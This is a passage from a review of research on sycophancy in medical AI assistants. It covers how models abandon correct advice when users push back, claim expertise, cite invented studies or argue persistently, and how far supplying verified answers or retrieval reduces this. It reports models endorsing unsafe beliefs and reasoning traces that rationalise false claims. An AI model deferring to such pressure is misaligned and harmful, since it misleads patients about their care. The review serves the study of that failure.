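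Comparing rates from different rows doesn't show which model is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 16.1% of its diagnoses in Kim, Luo and colleagues' study, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the least sycophantic model in Manoranjan and colleagues' study. The newer model may be better, but the two tests differ too much to tell. Peng and colleagues put the relevant guideline in the model's instructions, so their result doesn't describe models working from memory alone.

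Models seem to agree more often after more turns, but the effect of the number of turns is hard to separate from the effect of their content. In MedPRESS, 5.9% of first answers supported the unsafe belief and 84.3% clearly gave the safe advice. Support rose to 58.5% after the patient cited personal experience, fell to 39.0% after the patient cited friends and family, then rose to 73.4% with outside material and 75.7% with the final demand. Because every conversation uses the same order, the 75.7% could reflect the wording of the final demand as much as the four turns before it.

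The low starting rate shows that the models usually gave the safe advice before the patient objected, so most of these failures were not lookup errors. In 18.3% of conversations, the model avoided supporting the patient's belief on the first turn, supported it on the second, backed off on the third and supported it again on the last two.

### What the researchers count

Some headline rates include cases where the model moved to the correct answer. Peng and colleagues cite a rate of 58.19% from *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which tested older models on mathematics and medical advice. Only 14.66% of all cases were "regressive", meaning that the model gave up a right answer for the user's wrong one. The rest, about three-quarters of the 58.19%, were "progressive" cases, in which the user pushed the model towards the correct answer.

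Kim, Luo and colleagues count any reversal of the first answer as sycophantic, even one that may be an improvement. A model that drops a wrong diagnosis after a fair objection therefore scores worse than one that keeps it.

The scoring may also partly explain the study's most surprising result, that models change their answers more readily on questions with clear answers. Between 4.7% and 94.2% of first answers survived four pushbacks on open-ended diagnoses, compared with 7.7% to 49.7% on PubMedQA, where the model answers yes, no or maybe. But the judge counted a diagnosis as changed only if the new reply contradicted the old one, whereas any move between yes, no and maybe counted as a change on PubMedQA. A model that softened its position could therefore be scored as keeping its answer on a diagnosis but changing it on PubMedQA. Replacing o4-mini with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge on 500 of the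 diagnosis cases also made every model appear more resistant, although the order of the model families stayed the same.

The MedPRESS rubric counts a mixed answer as support for the patient's false belief. If the pregnant woman writes that she took ibuprofen at 32 weeks last time and the baby was fine, a model that warns her about the risks but tells her to keep to the lowest dose is scored as supporting her belief. This rule is sensible for medicine because the patient can take the dosing advice as permission and ignore the warning. However, it produces higher acceptance rates than a test that checks whether the model endorsed a false statement.

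The overall MedPRESS rate of 50.5% also combines four prompts, two of which tell the model not to be sycophantic. The rate was 58.0% under the plain prompt. Two human annotators largely agreed with the judge, a Qwen3-32B model, but they checked conversations from only one of the 20 configurations.

### Who is speaking

Christophe and colleagues found that a claim of expertise can remove much of a model's resistance to wrong suggestions. They compared suggesting a wrong answer with and without "I am a Medical Expert" before the suggestion. The table gives the adjusted score, which is roughly the share of false suggestions accepted.

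| Model | Plain suggestion | Expert's suggestion | Expertise stated in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The paper's text gives GPT-5.2 a value of 0.05 or less under the expert's suggestion, but its table gives 0.17. The table is more believable because it also shows an 11-point drop in the model's accuracy.

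For the last column, the system prompt describes the model as an assistant to a medical expert, and the user makes the plain suggestion. Most of the effect disappears, even though the model has much the same information about the user's expertise. If the model were weighing that expertise sensibly, its answers should not depend so heavily on where the expertise is mentioned.

Hazare and colleagues instead found that their vulnerable personas, including a medical student, drew more sycophantic responses than their authority figures did. The medical student had the highest rate, at 19.3%, compared with 1.7% for the least persuasive persona. The two studies do not directly conflict, because Christophe and colleagues compared an expert with a user who gave no background. Together, they suggest that models respond to several kinds of social cue, including authority.

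A personal story can also be persuasive. Manoranjan and colleagues' most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease and a long history of being dismissed by doctors. On average, models adopted this patient's belief in 43.0% of conversations, compared with 12.6% to 21.9% for the other three patients who named a diagnosis. By contrast, Peng and colleagues found no significant differences between five tactics, including fear, persistence and supposed research, which succeeded 35.1% to 39.3% of the time. Their patients used ten turns for every tactic, which may have evened out the results.

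### Which question and which claim

How often a model accepts a wrong suggestion can depend more on the medical question than on the model. In Ping and colleagues' follow-up trials, the odds of sycophancy were about 16 times the average for a question that attracts a lot of it, and 5.6 times the average for a highly sycophantic model. When the false claim came with the question, these figures were 67 and 3.2. This gap is probably larger in part because that design includes questions the model could not have answered anyway. The estimates for models are rough, since the study tested only five. Even so, the same model could have a low or a high rate depending on which questions a benchmark includes.

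Peng and colleagues also found that models agreed to 44.0% of demands for a CT scan but only 27.2% of demands for opioids. Opioids may be easier to refuse because their dangers are more obvious. In MedPRESS, however, the rate of unsafe agreement was highest, at 55.5%, in conversations about symptoms that needed medical care, where the danger was also obvious.

Manoranjan and colleagues varied how wrong the patient's belief was. Models adopted a close but incorrect diagnosis 32.1% of the time. The average across all types of wrong belief was 23.2%, which implies a combined rate of about 19% for unrelated diseases and diseases the researchers invented. Models were therefore more likely to accept a plausible claim, but they often accepted implausible ones too. Gemma-3-27B made an invented disease its leading diagnosis in half of the conversations.

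Four of the seven open models adopted invented diseases more often than real, unrelated ones. A model can compare a real disease with the patient's symptoms, but it knows no symptoms for an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome". Missing knowledge and deference probably both contribute to these errors. A model that does not recognize a disease should doubt that it exists, but some models accept the patient's word.

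### Size, medical training and reasoning

Larger models often resist wrong suggestions better, but the benefit depends on the kind of suggestion. In the Qwen 3 family, Christophe and colleagues' adjusted scores under the plain suggestion were 0.24 to 0.30 for models with up to 8 billion parameters and 0.08 to 0.11 for those with 14 billion or more. Under the expert's suggestion, the larger models scored between 0.34 and 0.44. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 0.38, worse than the smallest model's 0.27. The largest model's accuracy fell from 91.6% to 86.4% after plain suggestions and to 66.8% after an expert's. In the Llama 3 family, size made little difference even under the plain suggestion. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.21 and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.22.

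Medical training also makes models less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but they may give a vague answer instead of correcting it. MedGemma-27B accepted invented diseases in 26.2% of conversations, about half the rate of the general model, Gemma-3-27B. In MedPRESS, the smaller MedGemma-4B supported unsafe beliefs in 46.2% of its answers, compared with 67.9% for the equivalent Gemma model. But only 20.2% of its answers were clearly safe, compared with 16.4% for Gemma. Most of the unsafe answers it avoided were replaced by vague ones that neither supported nor rejected the belief.

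The evidence on reasoning models is mixed. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and Christophe and colleagues report that the steps often rationalise an expert's wrong suggestion. This is plausible, because a model that reasons well can build a better case for a false conclusion, but they do not count how many reasoning traces do this. One figure in their paper shows the reasoning versions of Qwen 3 collapsing under expert pressure, while the full table lists identical results for those versions under both suggestions.

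Reasoning does not reliably make sycophancy better or worse. Joy and Farhan ran four models with more and with less reasoning. With more reasoning, the first unsafe agreement came an average of 1.8 turns later for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.43 turns later for Qwen3-4B and 0.27 turns later for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but 0.41 turns earlier for Phi-4-Mini. The runs with more reasoning also allowed much longer outputs, which may account for some of the difference. Ping and colleagues found that reversals were more common when a model's reasoning re-examined its earlier answer. This is a correlation, and the re-examination could be a sign of doubt as easily as a cause of it.

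### Training that rewards agreement

The most common explanation for sycophancy is that people reward it during training. Developers show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts the raters' choices, typically through

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. If raters choose an agreeable but wrong answer over a correct one 60% of the time, the agreeable answer's score must be about 0.41 higher, and training will make the model more likely to give it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a rater who believes that ibuprofen is safe in late pregnancy may think the answer that agrees with her is more accurate.

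The usual source for this explanation is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023). According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, they found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks and concluded that it probably reflects how developers train these models. Finding it in assistants from different companies suggests a common cause, but doesn't show that the ratings are that cause, because the companies also train on similar text.

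Training for warmth is a related cause with more direct evidence. For a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained models to sound warmer. According to Manoranjan and colleagues, the warmer models validated users' incorrect beliefs more often. Because the researchers changed the training themselves, the result supports a causal claim, which a survey of finished products cannot do. It doesn't show how much of the sycophancy in commercial assistants comes from warmth.

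A model can respond kindly without agreeing. Peng and colleagues instructed all 19 models to be helpful and empathetic, and two never gave in. Kim, Luo and colleagues found phrases such as "You're absolutely right" in replies from both the models that yielded and those that resisted. The resistant models tended to acknowledge the objection and then explain why the diagnosis still held, whereas the others acknowledged it and built on it.

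### When listening to the user is reasonable

A model that is unsure of its answer should sometimes change it when a user disagrees. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to its own answer and $1-p$ to the user's. If a user is $L$ times as likely to make the claim when it is true as when it is false, the odds in favour of the model's answer become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1}{L}.$$

With $L=3$, a model that was 95% sure should be about 86% sure after the objection, while one that was 60% sure should fall to 33% and change its answer. On this account, models should yield more when they are less certain, when the user is better informed and when the claim is plausible. Repeating the claim should have almost no effect on the model's confidence, because repetition adds no new evidence.

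Some of the results fit this explanation. Models accept close diagnoses more often than unrelated ones, and they accept suggestions from experts more often than from users who give no background. Manoranjan and colleagues also asked models to rate their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5. Every model gave up diagnoses it had rated 5 less often than those it had rated lower. Because models rated nearly all their leading diagnoses 4 or 5, the researchers repeated the analysis for six open models, using token probabilities to measure confidence, and found similar results.

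But uncertainty cannot explain how easily models abandoned their most confident diagnoses. When the patient asked a neutral follow-up question, MedGemma-27B abandoned only 1.9% of the diagnoses it had rated 5 for confidence. When the patient expressed mild doubt without naming another disease, it abandoned 26.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 93.5%. Such doubt adds very little medical information. The models may have treated it as a request for a different diagnosis, but giving one for that reason would also be a way of pleasing the user.

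Kim, Luo and colleagues' results on PubMedQA seem to count even more strongly against uncertainty as the explanation, though they are weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its correct answers but only 68.4% of its incorrect ones, and nine of the ten models showed the same tendency. If uncertainty were the cause, and models are generally surer when they are right, they should abandon incorrect answers more often. But the researchers also noticed that models often chose "maybe" and stuck to it. "Maybe" is rarely correct in this set and is hard to argue against, so models may have kept more of their incorrect answers because many of them were noncommittal.

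Studies of what happens inside models could separate uncertainty from deference more directly. *When the market asks no price* describes one that found that models internally represented the correct answer while giving the one the user wanted. In medicine, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) examined models' replies to illogical requests for drug information in *When helpfulness backfires*. They concluded that models can comply even when they have the knowledge to identify the information as wrong. Both findings suggest that models defer to users rather than lack the relevant knowledge, though neither identifies the training step that produced this deference.

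The best-supported view is that uncertainty affects which answers models give up, while training makes them too ready to give up answers in general. The medical studies compare finished models, so they don't show how much each part of training contributes. To measure that, researchers would need to train one base model with and without preference ratings, then with and without training for warmth. They would then test each version with the same false claims, on questions that all versions had first answered with equally high confidence.

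### Do the newest models resist?

This problem may be fading. Five of the six leading models in Christophe and colleagues' study had adjusted scores of 0.04 or less when given a single plain suggestion. In Manoranjan and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did in 2.8% of conversations. Hazare and colleagues' overall rate was also low, at 7.1%, but their cases began with unanimously correct recommendations, which probably excluded the questions on which models are easiest to sway.

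These results support only the claim that the best recent models usually resist a simple falsehood. The same models do worse when the falsehood is more believable. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. After three turns of pressure towards a close diagnosis, each model's accuracy on MedQA fell by about 12 points. Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 24.0% of conversations even when the patient insisted on an invented disease.

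Recent models also accept wrong suggestions. In MedPRESS, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, supported unsafe beliefs in 66.1% of its answers, nearly the highest rate in the study. GPT-5.4-Mini had the lowest rate, at 21.9%, but still supported the belief at least once in half of its conversations. Peng and colleagues found that neither model size, release date nor medical benchmark scores consistently predicted which models would resist wrong suggestions. Two of the models they tested never failed, but each faced only 75 conversations, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 4%.

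The strongest systems could do better than these figures suggest, because Manoranjan and colleagues used the free versions of two commercial assistants with their reasoning modes turned off, and Joy and Farhan could not afford to test more of the leading closed models. But a good result on invented diseases would be weak evidence of how a model would answer the woman with back pain. Ibuprofen is a familiar drug that a professional might approve earlier in pregnancy, so her claim is closer to the plausible diagnoses that still mislead the best models tested.

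## Does having the right answer in view stop a model from accepting a false claim?

Putting the correct answer in the prompt makes models less likely to accept a false medical claim, but it doesn't always stop them. In the largest test, Ping and colleagues presented the same questions and false claims with and without the verified answer in the system prompt.

### The experiment

Ping and colleagues drew 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of questions and answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. They varied the user's role (physician, nurse, medical student or layperson), the evidence the user cited (none, one fabricated source or several), the timing of the false claim (with the question or after a correct answer), and whether the model had the verified answer. This produced 48 conditions. Each of five open models answered every question ten times in every condition,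 giving 1.2 million trials.

Without grounding, the system prompt contains only an instruction to give accurate, evidence-based health information. With grounding, it also contains MedQuAD's answer, labeled "the verified correct answer for this medical topic". In the ibuprofen example, the system prompt would contain the rule about week 28 under that label while the woman insisted that the drug was safe.

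For challenges, but not for claims that came with the question, the judge also counted replies that substantially retreated from the correct answer without endorsing the false one. This probably makes challenges look somewhat worse, so comparing rates with and without the verified answer is safer than comparing challenges with claims that came with the question.

| When the user makes the claim | Without the verified answer | With the verified answer | Fall in points | Relative fall |
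|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the question | 3.73% | 1.34% | 2.39 | 64% |
| After a correct answer | 7.80% | 6.30% | 1.50 | 19% |

The relative reductions in acceptance differ much more than the absolute ones. In 1,000 conversations of each kind, having the verified answer in view would stop the model from accepting the false claim about 24 times when the claim comes with the question and 15 times when it comes as a challenge.

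In the remaining 6.30%, roughly 18,000 trials, the model had the verified answer in its instructions and had just answered correctly, but then accepted the false claim. These reversals are the study's clearest evidence of sycophancy because a missing fact cannot explain them.

### Why grounding helps less after a challenge

The most likely reason is that the verified answer also supplies facts the model lacks, which affects only the rate for claims that come with the question. That rate covers all 599,982 usable trials, including those on questions the model could not have answered by itself. The challenge trials show how common such questions are. Their neutral first answers were correct 83.4% of the time without the verified answer and 96.6% of the time with it, so the verified answer supplied a missing fact in about 13 of every 100 trials. A model that has been given the fact should be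 less likely to repeat the user's error.

Those repairs could account for the whole fall from 3.73% to 1.34%. As in the earlier 1,000-question example, let $a_K$ be the acceptance rate on questions the model can answer and $a_U$ the rate on the others. If grounding changes neither rate, then

$$0.834\,a_K + 0.166\,a_U = 0.0373, \qquad 0.966\,a_K + 0.034\,a_U = 0.0134.$$

The solution is about 0.7% for $a_K$ and 19% for $a_U$. Both values are plausible, so a model could produce the published figures while being exactly as deferential as before. The 64% fall is therefore not, by itself, evidence of less deference. The solution doesn't prove that deference stayed the same either, because two equations in two unknowns usually have some solution.

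Challenge trials mostly avoid this problem because they include only cases where the model's first answer was correct (539,903 of 599,955). The verified answer can then help mainly by making the model keep that answer, so the 19% fall is better evidence that grounding reduces deference.

The 19% reduction in reversals may be an underestimate, because models can also pass the screen using facts they were just given. By the paper's percentages, about 290,000 trials passed with the verified answer and 250,000 without it. If models abandoned their answers in 20% of the extra 40,000 trials, the reversal rate in the other trials with the verified answer would be 4.1%, which is 47% lower than the rate without it.

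Lucky first answers would have the opposite effect, because seeing the verified answer would make a model less likely to abandon a correct guess, even if the model were no less deferential in general. This effect is probably smaller, because lucky guesses are rarer in free text than in multiple choice. These explanations are interpretations of the published totals, and Ping and colleagues do not test them directly.

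### Why the odds ratios look larger

Ping and colleagues also report the effect of grounding as odds ratios, 4.93 for claims that come with the question and 2.30 for challenges. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. The ratios calculated from the rates in the table are lower. The odds of accepting a claim that comes with the question are 2.9 times as high without the verified answer as with it, and the ratio for challenges is 1.3.

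The gap arises because the paper's figures come from a regression that gives every question and every model its own baseline:

$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(Y=1) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{role}} + \beta_{\text{evidence}} + \beta_{\text{grounding}} + u_{\text{question}} + v_{\text{model}}.$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the model accepts the claim, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The ratio of 4.93 compares the odds for the same model on the same question, while 2.9 comes from rates averaged over all models and questions. *Hospital-level associations with 30-day patient mortality after cardiac surgery* explains the same distinction between a multilevel regression, which compares patients within one hospital, and a marginal regression, which compares patients across all hospitals.

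The two ratios can differ even if both are correct. Suppose half the questions are easy to argue about and half are not, and removing the verified answer multiplies the odds of acceptance by five on every question. On the easy half, acceptance rises from 50% to 83.3%. On the other half, it rises from 1% to 4.8%. Average acceptance therefore rises from 25.5% to 44.1%, an odds ratio of only 2.3. Statisticians call this property noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* explains that it occurs even in an ideal randomised trial of unlimited size whenever the regression includes something that predicts the outcome.

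Models in this experiment give in far more often on some questions than on others, so a large gap is unsurprising. For challenges, keeping only the trials with a correct first answer probably widens the gap. The trials with the verified answer include more questions that the model finds hard, which raises their average reversal rate. Comparing each question with itself removes part of that imbalance.

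An odds ratio of 4.93 doesn't mean that acceptance is nearly five times as common without the verified answer. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials* lists differences and ratios of probabilities as measures without this limitation, so the percentages are a better guide to what an average user would see. The regression also assumes that grounding multiplies the odds by the same amount for every model, which the results below make hard to believe.

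### Which models and questions benefit

The verified answer almost eliminated acceptance in one case but barely changed it in others.

| Model | Claim with question, no verified answer | Claim with question, verified answer | Challenge, no verified answer | Challenge, verified answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.60% | 0.02% | 0.60% | 0.25% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.20% | 0.10% | 3.45% | 2.02% |
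| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.60% | 3.13% | 9.16% | 8.20% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.85% | 1.83% | 9.78% | 9.17% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 7.40% | 1.61% | 16.72% | 11.96% |

After a challenge, the reversal rate fell by 58% for GPT-OSS, 41% for Qwen3 and 28% for DeepSeek, but only 10% for Mistral and 6% for Qwen2.5. Only the three models with the largest falls are reasoning models. Reasoning may let a model check the user's claim against the verified answer. Five models are too few to establish this, especially since DeepSeek still had the highest reversal rate.

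Ping and colleagues found that models accepted false claims most often on questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk of it. Across both timings, providing the verified answer lowered acceptance on these questions from 20.18% to 13.65%, but this was still higher than the rate for any other category without the verified answer. Models may do worse on these questions because published estimates of how many people have a disease vary, so a wrong number can sound like another estimate. However, only 45 of the 500 questions were of this type.

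Treatment questions, the category closest to the ibuprofen example, showed the smallest relative benefit, with acceptance of false claims falling from 3.58% to 3.07%, or about 14%. Acceptance roughly halved for questions about causes and genetics and for general descriptions of a disease. These rates combine two effects: models learned answers they hadn't known, and they deferred less to false claims. The small fall for treatment could therefore mean that the models already knew most of the answers.

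### Physicians, students and invented studies

Models accepted false claims more often from users who said they had medical training. After a challenge, they accepted the false claim 5.05% of the time from laypeople, 5.77% from nurses, 8.15% from medical students and 9.01% from physicians. In Ping and colleagues' regression, the odds that a model accepted the claim were 2.62 times as high for physicians as for laypeople, 2.19 times as high for students and 1.23 times as high for nurses. The pattern was similar when the claim came with the question, except that students and physicians were about equally persuasive.

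The wording may explain the odd result that a student persuades a model more often than an experienced nurse. The student cites medical coursework, the nurse cites clinical experience, and the layperson cites something read online. Coursework is a reasonable source for a textbook fact, but one nurse's experience is weak evidence of how common a disease is. The experiment therefore varies both the user's role and the stated basis for the claim.

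When the false claim came with the question, citing one invented study raised acceptance from 1.99% without evidence to 2.53%, and appealing to invented guidelines and expert consensus raised it to 3.08%. But when the claim came as a challenge, the same kinds of evidence lowered acceptance from 8.69% to 6.63% and 5.67%, respectively.

Ping and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered the medical question can use a separate round of reasoning to examine a challenge. In the two models whose reasoning they analysed, 24.1% of sentences assessed the user and the fabricated evidence when the challenge came after the answer, compared with 18.2% when it came with the question. In one pair of trials about a taste disorder, Qwen3 flagged the citation as implausible when challenged after answering, and kept its answer. When the same claim and citation came with the question, it accepted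 them and invented an author and a method for the study.

The higher reversal rate without evidence may also come partly from the wording of the challenges. The version without evidence ends with "Are you sure about your previous answer?", a question that invites self-doubt. The versions with invented sources tell the model to reconsider but leave that question out. Not every model showed this pattern. For Qwen2.5, one invented study raised reversals from 7.91% to 12.55%, while several sources made no difference.

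### When reasoning returns to the earlier answer

Ping and colleagues examined 235,765 reasoning traces from DeepSeek and Qwen3 to see how models came to reject a verified answer in their instructions. All the traces came from trials that included this answer. GPT-5.2 labelled each sentence as medical reasoning, self-reflection, evaluation of the user, or other. Its labels agreed reasonably well with those of two human raters (average kappa 0.734), though the raters agreed better with each other (0.814).

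Self-reflection was reasoning about the model's own earlier claims rather than the disease. It made up more than 15% of the reasoning in 13% of challenge trials, compared with 6% of trials in which the claim came with the question. After a challenge, models gave in less than 2% of the time when there was little self-reflection and about 77% of the time when it made up more than 40% of the sentences, though few traces had that much. When the claim came with the question, the amount of self-reflection made little difference to how often models gave in.

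*When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes a similar case. Claude Sonnet 4 first defended its answer to a MedQA question with medical evidence. After the user challenged it repeatedly without supplying new evidence, it wrote that it needed to "carefully reconsider" and then switched to another option.

These traces show only an association, and, as Ping and colleagues note, written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. Another problem is that the labels count sentences that doubt or revise an earlier answer as self-reflection. The labelling instructions include "Maybe I confused it with another condition" as an example. A model about to change its answer would naturally write such a sentence, so the measure partly records the outcome it is supposed to explain.

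A causal test would have to vary self-reflection directly. For example, researchers could tell a model to check the user's claim only against the verified answer, then compare its reversals with those of a model told to re-examine its own reply.

### When the evidence doesn't state the answer

Unlike a verified answer, a retrieved passage may contain relevant facts without settling the question. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested models with different amounts of evidence in the prompt. For each of 770 claims from US climate assessments, the models had to choose how confident the assessments' experts were, from low to very high. The first version of the prompt contained only the claim, and later versions each added one more item: a description of the evidence, then the gaps in research, and finally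 the experts' explanation of their confidence. That explanation essentially states the answer, so the last version is the closest to oracle grounding.

The table gives accuracy when the user said that several researchers disagreed with the correct rating.

| Model | Claim only | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus experts' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
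| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

All four models did best when the prompt contained the experts' rating. Llama and Gemma did worse with partial evidence than with none, perhaps because a list of uncertainties gives a doubtful user something to cite. A user could cite medical guidance in the same way, such as the NHS line about short courses of ibuprofen in pregnancy.

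Even the best scores in the table are modest. About 54% of the claims had a "high" rating, so a model that always chose it would beat Llama and Gemma in the last column and nearly match the other two. The prompts also ended by telling the model to rate the claim "accordingly", so some models may have been following an instruction rather than accepting a belief. All 19 models were small open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters. The results support the idea that partial evidence can backfire, but they don't provide an error rate for medical assistants.

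Partial evidence can also help. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports a non-medical test in which the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. When the hint was confident, 81.8% of definite answers repeated the wrong answer if the supplied text was neutral, compared with 53.2% if the text gave partial evidence. When the hint was hedged, the figures were 58.6% and 29.5%. These percentages exclude abstentions, so they don't measure how often users would receive the wrong answer overall. The contrast with the climate test suggests that the effect of incomplete evidence depends on which answer it supports.

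### A patient record under pressure

Frontier models may do much better than the open models in these experiments when the answer is in the prompt. In *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026) tested 20 model configurations, including two versions of smaller models with a method that adjusts their internal activations. Every prompt included a patient's record. A typical question was which hospital service the record listed. The record might list Medicine, while the user insisted it listed Endocrinology.

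The pressure had five levels. The user first contradicted the model, then claimed to have rechecked the record, then to have checked it several times, then demanded explicit agreement, and finally cited a doctor named in the record. The published scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which would fit each score being the share of ten records on which the model held its answer. The table shows some of the sycophancy scores for unmodified models.

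| Model | Contradiction | Claimed check | Repeated checks | Demand to agree | Doctor's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.0 (2B) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
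| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

All 11 unmodified open models listed at 31 billion parameters or fewer scored zero at the last level. Two other sets of prompts, labeled "hallucination" and "combined" in the paper, also pressed false claims about the record. Judging by the scores across all three sets, Opus 5 accepted a false claim once in 150 tests and GPT-5.6 Sol did so three times.

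But ten records can't rule out occasional failures. A model that holds its answer on all ten could still fail about 26% of the time. The poor results for small models are better supported. In a test on 200 records, the unmodified MedGemma 1.5 gave in at some point in 570 of 600 sequences of questions.

The study did not test models without the record, so it cannot show how much the record helped. Adding that test wouldn't solve this, because without the record no model could identify which service was treating the patient. The task also differs from the ibuprofen question, where a model may have learned the rule in training. And a chart can change, so a clinician who says that a colleague has corrected it may be right. The best reply would report what is in the supplied record and suggest checking for a newer version. Tripathi and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and don't report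 how it handled such replies.

### What oracle grounding leaves out

Oracle grounding skips the search, so its results are optimistic for real systems. In Kim, Sohn and colleagues' work, the search found nothing relevant for 31% of questions. If grounding had no effect on those questions and its usual effect on the rest, the 19% fall in reversals would shrink to about 13%.

*VELD-QA* (2026) measures how much newer models' scores drop when the search misses a necessary page, though it uses long general documents rather than medical ones. When the search found every necessary page, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower with retrieved pages than with hand-picked ones. When it missed one, the gap was 35 to 39 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even when the search found everything, usually because it cited the right page but read the wrong value from it. Neither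 kind of failure shows up in the oracle test, which supplies the answer without competing pages.

Very small models may fail to use a passage even when it contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) examined 2,588 failures of this kind. At every model size, the most common failure was a reply that did not meaningfully overlap with the passage. The larger models in Ping and colleagues' study had less trouble, and 96.6% of their first answers were correct when they were given the verified answer.

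How a prompt describes the source of an answer may also affect whether a model accepts it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on general exam questions. The user endorsed one wrong option and an outside source endorsed another. When the models changed their answer, they chose the source's option more often if the prompt presented the source as more trustworthy. They were also more likely to follow a source with a higher stated accuracy.

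This supports the idea that evidence in the prompt competes with the user's claim to influence the answer. Shapira and colleagues also found that models followed the user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would see the reply. If models agreed only to please the user, they should have agreed less often in that case. Training on human approval could still have contributed, since a habit learned that way could persist even when the user won't see the reply.

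Ping and colleagues' prompt labels the answer as verified and correct, whereas retrieved passages usually have no such label and may disagree with one another. Evidence with a weaker label would probably influence the model less. The verified answer also stays the same whatever the user writes, while a real search may use the user's words, including the false claim.

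## What happens when the false claim shapes the search or brings its own evidence?

A false claim in a question can change which sources a search returns, and researchers have measured this in two commercial systems. Users can also supply one-sided evidence. In a test on exam questions, such evidence misled models far more often than a bare suggestion did. No published study seems to have tested current models with both a working search and false suggestions, so nobody knows how often a false claim that shapes the search leads to a wrong answer.

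### How a premise gets through the search

Suppose the pregnant woman asks what dose of ibuprofen she should take for back pain at 32 weeks. The simplest systems encode her question as written, so "dose", "back pain" and "32 weeks" all influence which passages they retrieve. A system that rewrites queries could shorten it to "ibuprofen dose for back pain", dropping the only sign that she is pregnant. In Kim, Sohn and colleagues' set-up, the model first drafts an answer to use as the query. If the draft gives a dose, the system will look for text that resembles a dosing instruction.

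Any of these queries could closely match a dosing table for adults. The MHRA's warning also mentions ibuprofen and weeks of pregnancy, so the search may well select it, but could also miss it. A relevance filter might not help, because a dosing table is relevant to a question about doses.

If the search returns only dosing tables, the model can correct the premise only from what it learned in training. If the results also include the warning, the model still has to give it priority over the dose. Otherwise, it may copy the adult dose from the table.

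Her objection could also misdirect the search. If the system searches again after she insists that ibuprofen is "safe right up to the birth", the closest passages could be about taking painkillers after birth. All of these effects are plausible given how vector search works, but no experiment has traced them for this question.

### Loaded queries in real search engines

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, the preprint of their position paper, come closest to measuring the effect in working systems. They put 178 queries to Google's AI Overview and to Perplexity. For 28 medical procedures, they asked both why the procedure is safe and why it is dangerous, then compared the web pages that the two answers cited. Their measure is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of pages in both sets by the number in either:

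$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The overlap between the pages cited in the two answers averaged 0.16 for Google and 0.31 for Perplexity. If each answer cited ten pages, about three would be shared for Google and five for Perplexity. When both answers cited the same page, they used very different parts of it. For example, one answer could take only the risks from a balanced page on double mastectomy, and the other only the benefits.

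Some of this difference may come from rewording alone, because search engines can return different pages even when the slant of the question stays the same. A fair baseline would be the overlap between the results of two queries with the same slant, such as "complications of breast biopsies" and "what are complications of breast biopsies". Wong and colleagues ran queries like these, but their main overlap figures cover only the safe and dangerous wordings.

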